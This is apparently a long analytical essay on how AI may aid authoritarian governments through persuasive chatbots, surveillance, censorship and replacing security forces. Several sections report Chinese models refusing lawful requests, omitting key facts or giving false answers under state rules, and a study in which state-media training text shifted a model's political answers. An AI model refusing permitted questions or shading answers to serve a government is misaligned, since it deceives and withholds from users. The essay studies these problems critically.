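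Fear of surveillance could make a persuasive chatbot harder to train. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reply-picking model on 56,283 conversations with people who had little reason to hide their opinions. People who suspect that the police can read the conversation may pretend to agree. A government that trained a chatbot on their answers might get one that was good at eliciting preference falsification.

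### State media in the training data

Chatbots learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so a government can influence their answers by influencing what is online. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens with Chinese state media. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages from about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

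About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents contained such passages. That is only 1.64 percent of the total, but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Just 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company could not remove most of this text by excluding those sites.

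To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open model, extra training on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled articles on similar topics had a smaller effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democracy.

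Llama 2 was trained on relatively little Chinese text, which may have made it easy to influence. The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. A similar pattern held across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there. Questions asked in the local language tended to produce more pro-government answers when the country's press was less free.

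These comparisons show how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. Chinese writers might also write more favourably about China than English-language writers do, even without direction from the state. But state media is probably part of the explanation, because scripted articles swayed the model more than other Chinese text did in the retraining experiment. The problem persists in newer models. Solomon Messing, a co-author, found that they complete distinctive state-media phrases at substantially higher rates than older models do, though they may have memorised more text of every kind.

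A student in Beijing who gets past the firewall and questions a foreign chatbot in Chinese may still receive a diluted version of the official account. Waight and colleagues believe governments have so far had this influence unintentionally, but they now have a reason to seek it. Roberts told Truex that Russia had put many websites online so that they would end up in training data. Developers can resist to some extent. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filter Russian-language text on subjects where Russian law suppresses every view but the state's.

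### Censored chatbots

China also regulates chatbots directly. Rules from 2023 require them to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must complete a security assessment before offering one to the public. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the think tank CEIAS, counts 611 AI services registered with the regulator by November 2025.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese models and five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 percent of them, and the American models less than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and 8 to 22 percent of their answers were completely wrong, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned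 winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Another discussed internet regulation in China without mentioning the Great Firewall.

Chinese training text alone does not explain the difference. If it did, the Chinese models would have been much more open in English, but switching languages mattered less than where a company had built the model. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, dated from before the 2023 rules took effect. That suggests the rules made a difference, although ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its fewer refusals, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove the cause.

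Chinese chatbots have much the same priorities as the human censors of 2013. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that they refuse requests for help with organising people much more often than requests to express a political opinion, even when the proposed activity is lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. But they also refuse many requests for criticism that calls for no action. Three of the models could correctly label such criticism as harmless 95 percent of the time, so confusing it with organising does not explain their refusals. The companies are probably being cautious, as the Russian media firms were when they rejected political advertisements without being told to.

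A refusal shows users that there is something to hide, but they are less likely to notice when a fluent answer leaves out the main fact. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusals to such answers in models that interpret images. Pan and Xu argue that the harm is greatest for people who know little about a subject and want basic facts. People who ask about Liu Xiaobo to test the censorship already know who he is.

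For now the censorship is often clumsy. Pan told Truex that she was using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, to plan her relatives' visit to the Great Wall when the conversation touched on Mao Zedong. The whole chat vanished, including the ticket prices and opening times. If this happens often, people who never ask about politics will learn that the chatbot is censored, much as the 2014 Instagram block drew attention to the firewall.

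### A few central sources

Social media let millions of people publish. Roberts thinks chatbots may be reversing that, because people now take their questions to models and a few companies make the best ones. She compares this to television before cable, when most people got their information from a handful of channels that governments could easily co-opt. China can block ChatGPT and leave most of its citizens with domestic models.

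Pan considers AI's role as a source of information more important than its role as a persuader. If people rely on the same few models both to write what others read and to learn about the world, whoever controls those models has great influence. She sees some hope in Chinese companies publishing many of their models, because anyone with the skill can retrain a copy to remove some of the censorship. Few people probably will, since retraining a model is much harder than using a free VPN, and few people in China bothered to do even that.

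The Chinese state has also built its own chatbot. Reuters (2026) reported in June that Xinhuanet, a company owned by the state news agency Xinhua, planned to invest over 1.1 billion yuan (more than 150 million dollars) in an AI agent for "learning, researching, and disseminating Xi Jinping Thought". Xinhua launched it on 26 June as Xinhua Yudian (Xinhua, 2026). It answers questions about the news, traces quotations to their source and drafts articles.

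Its main audience seems to be officials. The Chinese launch notice, Xinhua's *新华语典，重磅发布！* (2026), presents it as a way to check political wording, follow public opinion online and write government documents. In November one of its developers wrote in Xinhua's *新华走笔丨“典悟”新华* (2026) that several hundred thousand people had used it. He also described asking veteran journalists to correct its answers, for example on the difference between two words for an official's inspection visit. Getting such details right helps officials display loyalty whatever they believe, as in the performances Wedeen saw in Syria. So far the tool looks more like an aid to such displays than a way to win over the public.

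### What happens to the old limits

AI removes most of the labour of writing propaganda. A model could produce in a day the posts that officials in Zhanggong wrote in a year. But labour was not much of an obstacle in China, where officials already wrote such posts on a large scale. The savings matter more to poorer governments. Roberts points out that posts no person reads can still become training data for the next model, which gives mass-produced text a new use.

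*Tailoring* is harder to judge. The British experiments found little benefit, and Gitmez and Sonin's model predicts none. But those experiments tailored the arguments for a fixed position, while a government could also choose whom to address and which subjects to avoid with them. If a broadcast wins over 15 listeners in every 100 and repels 5, leaving out those 5 would raise the net gain from 10 to 15. Roberts also notes that targeting may have little effect on average and still matter for a few important people, such as the second person to join the riot in Granovetter's example.

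Some companies already offer to find such people. In a sales document, the Chinese firm GoLaxy describes monitoring 9.66 million Twitter users and 180,000 users in Hong Kong. From these it picked out more than 3,000 leading participants in two political disputes and over 100 online opinion leaders. The company says China's security ministry and other state bodies use parts of the system. These are a seller's claims about finding people, which is easier than persuading them.

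Propaganda that people have to choose to read still competes for scarce attention. A chatbot they already use for work or homework avoids this problem, but it can influence their politics only when politics comes up, and most requests have nothing to do with politics.

Of the limits on propaganda, chatbots may weaken *distrust of the source* the most. Truex thinks Chinese readers know the *People's Daily* is biased and allow for it. They cannot easily do the same when a chatbot repeats an article without naming the paper it came from. Waight and colleagues call this laundering. Laundering works only while people trust chatbots, though, and Pan notes that social media users already fill comment sections with accusations that a post is AI-written.

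AI can change people's views as well as affirm them. In the British experiments, people who initially disagreed with a statement moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Part of that difference arises because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can move only five points further toward agreement. The statements were about public policy, where a model can easily produce facts that people have never heard. It would probably be less persuasive on claims they could check for themselves.

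AI could also make some displays of power less effective, because even a weak government can now use it to fill a website with praise for its leader. Displays that require cooperation should lose less of their effect. A portrait in every shop window still shows that thousands of shopkeepers obeyed, and a ban on rival chatbots still shows that the government can control companies.

### Chatbots used from childhood

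The adults in the British experiments talked to a model for minutes. A child could use a state-approved chatbot for ten years, which would be more like schooling than like a broadcast. This is an inference from the research on schools, not a measured effect of chatbots.

Like a school, a chatbot could reach people while they are young and keep teaching them for years. It could put a political message into any homework question, as Nazi schools did in mathematics. It might also influence children who have other sources of information, since following foreign media did not seem to protect Chinese students from the influence of their textbooks.

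A ruler who delivered school lessons through software would depend less on the cooperation of teachers. In communist Poland, many teachers sided with the opposition.

A chatbot may not indoctrinate pupils as well as school does. Pupils have to attend lessons and pass exams, but they can close a chatbot once it has done their homework. Software would also have done little about the Polish pupils and parents who, like the teachers, no longer took ideology classes seriously. If a chatbot tells a child that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist and a parent corrects this, the child may start to doubt the chatbot's other answers.

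## AI as watcher and censor

The Stasi collected more information than its officers could use. Its informers had roughly 2.5 million meetings a year. If each meeting had produced a 500-word report, the reports would have totaled 1.25 billion words a year. At a hypothetical price of a dollar per million words, a language model could process them all for $1,250. Even at a hundred times that price, the processing would cost no more than the salaries of a few officers.

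AI can also transcribe phone calls, match faces to ID photos and summarize years of someone's messages in a paragraph. Margaret Roberts told Truex that governments might then depend less on human agents, whose interests can differ from the government's. Jennifer Pan was less sure that AI would save work overall, because the same models are producing so much new text for officials to sort through.

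Chinese police had databases and cameras long before they had language models, and the best evidence on digital surveillance comes from those earlier systems.

### Databases and street cameras in Chinese counties

A government that cannot tell its most determined opponents from the merely discontented may try to keep everyone content, for example by spending more on welfare. If it can identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, therefore predicted that better surveillance would lead to more political arrests and less welfare spending.

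Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a police surveillance system that China's central government began funding in 2001. Its first phase connected population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. The system also tracked blacklisted petitioners, people who take complaints to higher authorities. If one of them booked a ticket to Beijing, it alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. By the end of 2005, about 40 prefectures (the level of government above counties) had finished this phase and about 280 had not.

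In the following two years, the finished system raised spending on police and courts by 4 to 12 percent in the counties that had it, depending on the estimation method. Welfare spending grew more slowly in those counties than elsewhere.

The second phase added street cameras, which 660 counties and urban districts had piloted by 2012. The cameras led to about 0.1 extra political prisoners per county each year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. This effect had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide.

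The finding on spending is less secure than the one on arrests. Xu identified the 40 prefectures from a list of police departments that the ministry had praised for their work on the project. These keen departments might have increased their spending anyway, although spending in the two groups had followed similar trends until then. Neither finding shows whether the surveillance prevented protest.

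### Facial recognition and unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked at protest directly in *AI-tocracy*. They searched about three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from makers of facial-recognition AI. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. They also used news reports to count 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

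Police bought more AI in the quarter after local unrest, so the places with the most AI might simply be those with the most trouble. To get around this, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but which nobody chooses. From 18 measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, they predicted how much unrest to expect in each prefecture. They then checked whether protest-friendly weather had less effect where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, they estimated

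**U = a × A + b × W + c × (A × W) + controls + error**

where U is unrest, A is the AI that police had bought by the previous quarter and W is how much the weather favoured protest. The term b is the effect of the weather where police had an average amount of AI, and c is how much extra AI changes that effect. They put b at 0.92 and c at −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter. The margin of error on c runs from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

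Where the police had bought more high-resolution cameras along with the AI, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without AI made no difference, perhaps because nobody had time to go through the footage. AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, so the result does not just reflect local governments' interest in new technology. After buying AI, police departments hired fewer people and put a larger share of recruits in desk jobs.

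Although the weather was random, the purchases of AI were not. A department that buys AI after a protest may also recruit more informants, which the researchers could not observe. In average weather, places with more AI and cameras had more unrest than other places, and they had less only when the weather was somewhat better for protesting. This is good evidence that AI helped police contain flare-ups, but it doesn't show that AI made a place calmer overall. Beraja and colleagues do not think that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

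Firms that received their first security contract in a place with recent unrest produced almost 50 percent more software over the next two years than they otherwise would have. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting, which makes the technology available to other governments.

Xu's data end in 2017 and Beraja and colleagues' in 2020, before governments had language models that could do much of the work of surveillance and censorship. Police can use facial recognition to identify who was in a square, but not to learn what those people had been writing to each other.

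### Surveillance in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who sent a colleague a private joke about immortality. The message stayed on the sender's computer but disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague.

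Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, writes that WeChat and other large platforms now use AI to scan text, photos and videos as people post them, and leave ambiguous cases to human reviewers. Leaked documents show that the systems China exports work similarly. Software scores people's online behaviour and flags suspicious users, and human analysts decide what to do about them.

A new Chinese law will create more monitoring and censorship work. The Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's *Explained* (2026). It makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity in their children. Jamestown Foundation's *New Law Engineers Unity* adds that the law expands reporting and surveillance.

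In their essay *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (November 2026) argue that only AI can realistically supply the labour to enforce rules this broad. They expect the government to use AI to find and delete forbidden content, produce approved content, and compile intelligence on people it wants to watch. For example, the law directs local governments to build early-warning systems for ethnic affairs.

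For now, AI handles some minority languages badly. The models that Lopez tested would write hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. Weak safeguards in a language do not prove that a model cannot recognise forbidden posts in it, but both problems probably come from a shortage of training text. The essay reports that the state has made progress in building training data for these languages, though the commercial models people use have not yet benefited. Writing in Kazakh may therefore offer some protection from automated censorship, but probably not for long.

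Other governments have used AI to find individual offenders. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he held a one-man demonstration in 2019. Iran installed street cameras to detect women who broke its rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking the rules. The cameras also did not prevent mass protests in January 2026, which the regime survived by killing protesters.

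### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the police already have on file, but they are much more sceptical that it can search a whole population for future troublemakers. Such software gives each person or message a risk score, and someone has to decide how high a score should count as a threat. Lowering that threshold helps the police catch more real opponents but also makes them catch more innocent people, a trade-off Anastasopoulos and Lian call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

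The dilemma is worst when the base rate, the share of people who really are threats, is very low. Suppose that a system scans a million people, of whom ten are threats. It is 99 percent accurate both ways, so it flags 99 percent of the threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It correctly flags about ten people. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 false positives. In general, the chance that a flagged person is a real threat is

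**(s × b) / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]**

where b is the base rate, s is the share of threats that the system flags and f is the share of innocent people that it flags. Here b is 0.00001, s is 0.99 and f is 0.01, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

#### Whether better AI would help

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, because the result depends on the false positive rate, f, which better AI could reduce. Among a million innocent people, a system that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 instead of one in 100 would produce ten false positives instead of 10,000.

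Police could also check everyone twice. Suppose that a second system, as accurate as the first, examines only the people whom the first one flagged. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second clears 99 percent of the false positives and leaves about 100. A third would leave about one:

| Method | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.9 | 10,000 |
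| Two independent checks | 9.8 | 100 |
| Three independent checks | 9.7 | 1 |
| Two checks with some shared errors | 9.8 | 1,090 |

The last row is more realistic. A historian who studies banned movements will look suspicious in both her search history and her messages, for the same innocent reason. The table assumes that a tenth of the false positives are people like her, whom every check of this kind will flag. The second check clears almost all of the others but leaves these 1,000, and further checks of the same kind would not clear them either. A different kind of evidence, such as a report from someone who knows her, would help more. AI may therefore make human informers more useful to the police instead of replacing them.

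Ten thousand flags may also be less of a problem than they seem, because the police don't have to arrest everyone they flag. By Minxin Pei's estimate, China's two main watch lists already hold about 5,000 to 9,000 names per million people, nearly as many as the system in this example would flag. The police cannot have a team follow each of these people, but they could have software read their messages.

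Better AI would not help much with people who haven't yet decided what to do. In the example, being a threat is a fixed trait that leaves traces. That assumption is reasonable for an organiser, who has to recruit people and arrange meetings, but not for someone who would join a march only once it was large, because he hasn't yet made a decision that his messages or searches could reveal. AI should therefore help most against small groups of organisers, whom the Stasi could already infiltrate.

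### Whether a government minds false positives

A government that wants people to be afraid may not care that most of the people it flags are innocent. Suppose the police in the example punished everyone the system flagged. An opponent would face a 99 percent chance of punishment and an obedient citizen a 1 percent chance. Nearly everyone punished would be innocent because opponents are rare, but their rarity doesn't change the odds each person faces, so each would still be far safer obeying.

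Deterrence weakens if the police lower the threshold so far that obedience offers little protection. If they flagged 60 percent of innocent people, someone with a grievance would have much less to lose by acting on it. Xu cites research finding that indiscriminate repression deters people less than targeted repression does and can provoke them to mobilise. Even if the police flagged only 1 percent, they would be punishing 10,000 of every million innocent people, and this could also provoke those people's relatives and friends.

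Nandong uses a formal model in *State surveillance and collective dissent* to show how surveillance could both deter and encourage dissent. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which frightens them. But if they also have public information, surveillance can encourage dissent by helping them coordinate.

Fear also depends on what people believe about the system. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare AI surveillance to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching them. People censor themselves because the system might be monitoring them, even if it usually isn't. Obvious mistakes spoil this effect by showing that the system's judgments are guesses. A government that rules through fear may therefore tolerate many false positives as long as the public does not hear about them.

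### Censors without enough examples

Software that removes forbidden posts has to learn what they look like. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression makes this harder, because frightened people stop writing such posts. He calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes a test by Yang, who scored ten million posts from the Chinese social media site Weibo with a model that a Chinese company used to detect political sensitivity. Training on more censored posts barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, who could write more freely, improved it significantly.

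Yang also found that the software was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and that the loss of accuracy was greater in a crisis, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). In a crisis, people suddenly write things they have avoided for years. The software was trained on few such posts, so it is less accurate when the government needs it most.

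A government can get some of the missing examples from abroad. Yang and Roberts point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies helps autocracies train repressive AI. Law thinks this only partly solves the problem, because people inside China use puns and code words that are rare on foreign sites. He suggests that Chinese people write plainly on those sites, so censors cannot learn the codes from them.

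The data problem is probably smaller for language models than for the software Yang tested, which had to learn from posts that someone had already labelled. A language model has been trained on a great deal of uncensored text and can follow a written instruction such as "remove any joke about the leader's age".

However, someone still has to know what to tell the model to remove. Before November 2022, no censor had a reason to ask for pictures of blank paper to be deleted. A chatbot's own censorship can also make it less useful to the government. Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek sometimes refused to analyse Chinese legal documents or got them wrong. A government could presumably order an uncensored version for its own officials.

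### Evasion and unreliable officials

People change their behaviour once they know what a system looks for. Protesters in Hong Kong hid behind masks and umbrellas and pointed lasers at cameras, and Russian activists painted their faces to confuse facial recognition. Others leave their phones at home or move from public posts to private chats. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a model trained on last month's behaviour will always lag behind current behaviour.

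But evading surveillance has drawbacks too. A protester without a phone is harder to track, but she also can't find out where the crowd is going or send anyone a video of it. Most people in China put up with the firewall rather than set up a VPN, and they may be just as unwilling to take daily precautions against surveillance. If only committed activists take them, the police can still follow everyone else, including the activists' friends.

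Activists can also use AI to fight back, as Roberts pointed out to Truex. She expects governments and citizens to keep adapting to each other in "a cat and mouse game". To adapt, a government needs honest information from its own officials. Software can replace some of the people who watch and read, but local officials still enter data, adjust thresholds and decide which alerts to pass on. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability, and to exaggerate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have a reason to overstate the systems' accuracy.

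AI could help the central government catch some of what local officials hide. If a county reports a quiet month, Beijing could have a model compare that report with local posts and camera footage. This would work only if the county could not tamper with the footage or delete the posts first. Since March 2022, China has required large platforms to register recommendation algorithms that can affect public opinion, and to update the filings when the algorithms change. Beijing can learn about the software of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent from these filings, but not about a protest that a county official has hidden.

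### Health codes and blank paper

During the COVID pandemic, China ran the closest thing so far to an automated scoring system for a whole population. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Anastasopoulos and Lian use this system as their main example of the calibration dilemma.

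The app wrongly gave some people red codes, and they had to go into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite a March 2020 news report that blamed some of these cases on errors in phone location data.

Officials also abused the system. In 2022, customers of rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their money after a corruption scandal. When they tried to travel there to protest, local officials reportedly turned their health codes red. Customers still protested over the frozen accounts that July, and the protest ended in violence.

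The Henan case is better evidence that a system built for one purpose can quickly serve another than it is of the calibration dilemma. The software had not mistaken the depositors for a threat. Officials knew who they were, wanted to stop them, and used the app to do so without sending police to every station. The case also shows how such a change can become a scandal. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, propose that people's reactions to digital surveillance depend on how intrusive it is and whether they know the state means to control them with it, and after Henan it was harder to believe that the codes were only about health.

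In October 2022 someone hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacking the surveillance state and calling for action against the "dictator". The next month people in several cities protested against lockdowns, and some also made political demands. Many held up blank sheets of paper, so the protests became known as the White Paper protests. The blank sheets gave censors no words to search for, but people understood what the protesters meant. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, writes in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that the movement had grown over months despite extensive online censorship and surveillance.

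On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of COVID rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people push back, then abruptly loosens it.

The label overstates how much the episode was a failure of prediction. People were angry about the lockdowns themselves, which confined whole neighbourhoods regardless of the colour of anyone's code. More accurate codes would have spared some people an unnecessary quarantine but would not have ended the policy. The government was also under economic and administrative strain, so the protests may not have been the only reason it changed course.

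The protests are better evidence about the limits of surveillance in general. China had cameras, phone tracking, censors and millions of informants, yet it failed to prevent simultaneous protests in several cities. Better AI might have detected the mood earlier, by summarising millions of complaints for officials in Beijing, and might have recognised the blank sheets as a protest symbol within minutes of the first photographs. But the police in Shanghai were waiting for instructions from Beijing on whether to use force, and faster software would not have supplied them.

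### Which limits AI removes

AI comes close to removing the limit on how much the police can read. A language model could search every telephone conversation the Stasi recorded and every letter it opened for a particular name or plan. It can search only what has been recorded, but phones and cameras now record much of what informers once had to overhear.

Several other limits become weaker:

- Human watchers concentrate on people the authorities already suspect, while software can look at everyone, although it is much better at finding organisers than people who might follow them.
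- A machine has no grudge against its neighbours and no bonus to protect, so it avoids some of the false reports that informers make. It still depends on officials who may have reasons to distort its data.
- Xu points out that digital surveillance is easier to disguise than a network of informers. People who don't have to suspect their friends may also trust each other more, so a government could watch them without doing as much of the damage that the Stasi did to East German society.
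- Evasion remains possible, but it takes more effort when cameras and phones are everywhere.

It is less clear that surveillance as a whole will become cheaper. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan (about $199 billion) on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. Law says it is uncertain whether AI has reduced these costs much. A government that monitors more may also find more people to investigate, as Chinese counties did when better surveillance led them to spend more on police.

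A government does not learn from AI what people would do if they stopped being afraid, and many of them do not know themselves. An alert also stops a protest only if someone is willing to act on it.

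## Soldiers, police and insiders

A ruler who knows whom to arrest still needs people to make the arrests. Soldiers, police and officials may refuse his orders. The ministers and generals closest to him may also decide to replace him.

### How dictators fall

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city. The crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he step down. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was a prisoner, and after a brief military trial soldiers executed him and his wife.

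In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik looked at authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death, an election or some other constitutional process. Of the 303 for whom he could establish what happened, insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964 counts as one.

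The count lists one cause for each ruler's fall, though many falls had several. Ceaușescu might have survived the crowds if the army had kept shooting. A general may also turn on a president because crowds convince him the president is finished. The figures are therefore better evidence that rulers should fear their colleagues than that they can ignore the public.

Coups have also become rarer. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended Svolik's data to 2012. They define a coup more narrowly, as an illegal seizure of power by the military. About half of autocrats lost power through a coup in the 1960s and 1970s, compared with fewer than 10 percent in the last decade of their data. The share who fell to mass revolts rose from 4 percent to 12 percent after the Cold War.

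Svolik argues that coups happen because no court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies. If the dictator takes more than his share of power, his allies' only real protection is the threat to remove him. They may hesitate because they could be killed if a coup fails, and a ruler who succeeds in several power grabs can become too strong for anyone near him to challenge. Svolik thinks this happens rarely. Among the rulers who managed it, Stalin died of a stroke, Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign invasion, and Muammar Gaddafi fell to an uprising.

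### When security forces stop obeying

Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. They explain the gap partly by the choices that soldiers and police face. A soldier who deserts to armed rebels risks being killed by them, and he can justify shooting at gunmen more easily than at an unarmed crowd. Governments also face a stronger backlash for killing peaceful protesters, provided people at home and abroad find out.

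The comparison may overstate how well nonviolence works. People are more likely to protest peacefully where they already expect the army to hold its fire, so a government's weakness could explain both why people chose nonviolence and why they succeeded.

According to Levine's notes on Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), security forces defected in 60 percent of the larger nonviolent campaigns. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables for the book in April 2026, so this figure needs some caution. It also doesn't show how often defections decided the outcome, because soldiers may abandon a government once they see it is losing.

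Protest has become less successful since then, a decline that began well before governments had language models. Peace Magazine, citing Chenoweth's later research, reports that under 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions and 8 percent of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center says that governments have defeated about 90 percent of mass movements for democracy since 2010. One possible reason, according to Peace Science Digest, is that governments have become better at preventing defections. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) also cites changes in the movements themselves.

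### Iran in January 2026

The protests that Iran's street cameras failed to prevent began on 28 December 2025 over severe economic hardship and spread to all 31 provinces. Sato (2026), the United Nations' independent expert on Iran, writes in the report *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* that the authorities cut off almost all telecommunications on 8 January and that the shooting intensified the same day. Witness accounts and video showed security forces firing rifles from rooftops and machine guns mounted on vehicles, often at people's heads and chests. In the city of Rasht, they shot at a crowd that witnesses described as peaceful. Many people fled into the bazaar, which caught fire, and armed men shot at them as the flames drove them out.

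The death toll remains disputed:

- Iran's government says 3,117 people died. De Ruiter (2026), in *Iran offers first government-issued death toll from security crackdown on protesters*, reports that the Interior Ministry and an official foundation for the families of the war dead issued this figure.
- Iran Human Rights, a campaign group, counted at least 3,428 dead protesters by 14 January, mostly from sources in the health ministry. *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran* (2026), its announcement, calls this an absolute minimum.
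- HRANA, a rights group in the United States with contacts inside Iran, had confirmed 7,015 deaths by 15 February and was reviewing another 11,744. At least 6,508 of the confirmed dead were protesters and 214 belonged to the security forces.
- Iran International, an opposition news outlet, estimated 12,000, and sources told CBS News that the toll could reach 20,000, according to Human Rights Activists in Iran's *Iran Announces 3,117 Deaths in Protest Crackdown* (2026).
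- Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it may have exceeded 30,000.

HRANA's confirmed count is probably the safest minimum. It was about 4,900 on 21 January, according to The National (2026), so the lower figures from that month may have been early. The government's count is also suspect because the government classified 690 of the dead as terrorists and said that terrorists had killed the rest. Yet families told Sato that officials demanded $5,000 to $7,000 for the return of a body, apparently to pressure them into signing papers saying the dead person had belonged to the Basij, a pro-government militia.

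Some men may have refused to shoot, but enough obeyed. By about 12 January the protests had largely subsided.

Stephan and Chenoweth's reasoning suggests why the killing didn't split the security forces. The government took three measures, none of which required AI. The shutdown hid much of the killing from the public. Officials called protesters terrorists, which can make a soldier feel less guilt about killing them. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that the government used foreign Shia militias, whose members were less likely to have friends or relatives in the crowd.

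### Amodei's argument

Later that month Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay warning of AI's imminent risks (Fortune, 2026). In a passage that Truex quotes, he argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". A government that used AI instead, he argues, would not face those limits. His greatest fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

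The limits he describes are real, but they still allowed a great deal of cruelty in Iran. They seem to depend on fear of punishment as well as conscience. The Romanian army and the police in Leipzig held back when their governments looked likely to fall and anyone who fired might soon have had to answer for it. A drone has no relatives in the crowd and no reason to fear a trial under the next government. Replacing soldiers with drones would help a government most where its soldiers were wavering. It would add less in a country like Iran, where the government already had enough men willing to kill.

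#### Which jobs AI could take over

Current AI could do much of the desk work in Iran's crackdown. Intelligence agencies reportedly collected lists of social media followers in bulk, and software could search those lists for organisers. By mid-February the authorities had referred over 10,500 people for prosecution, and a language model could draft the charges. Cutting off the internet required few people even without AI, because the state controls the connections to the outside world.

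Shooting people from a rooftop requires a weapon as well as software. Amodei cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that drone warfare has arrived, but says the drones there are not yet fully autonomous. He imagines swarms of millions or even billions of drones that could follow every citizen, which would take better AI and an enormous manufacturing effort.

Other jobs would need robots that can handle people without killing them. Iranian security forces searched hospitals room by room, dragged off wounded protesters and stopped people in the street to look through their phones. A drone could frighten people into staying indoors, but it couldn't easily do any of these things or run a prison.

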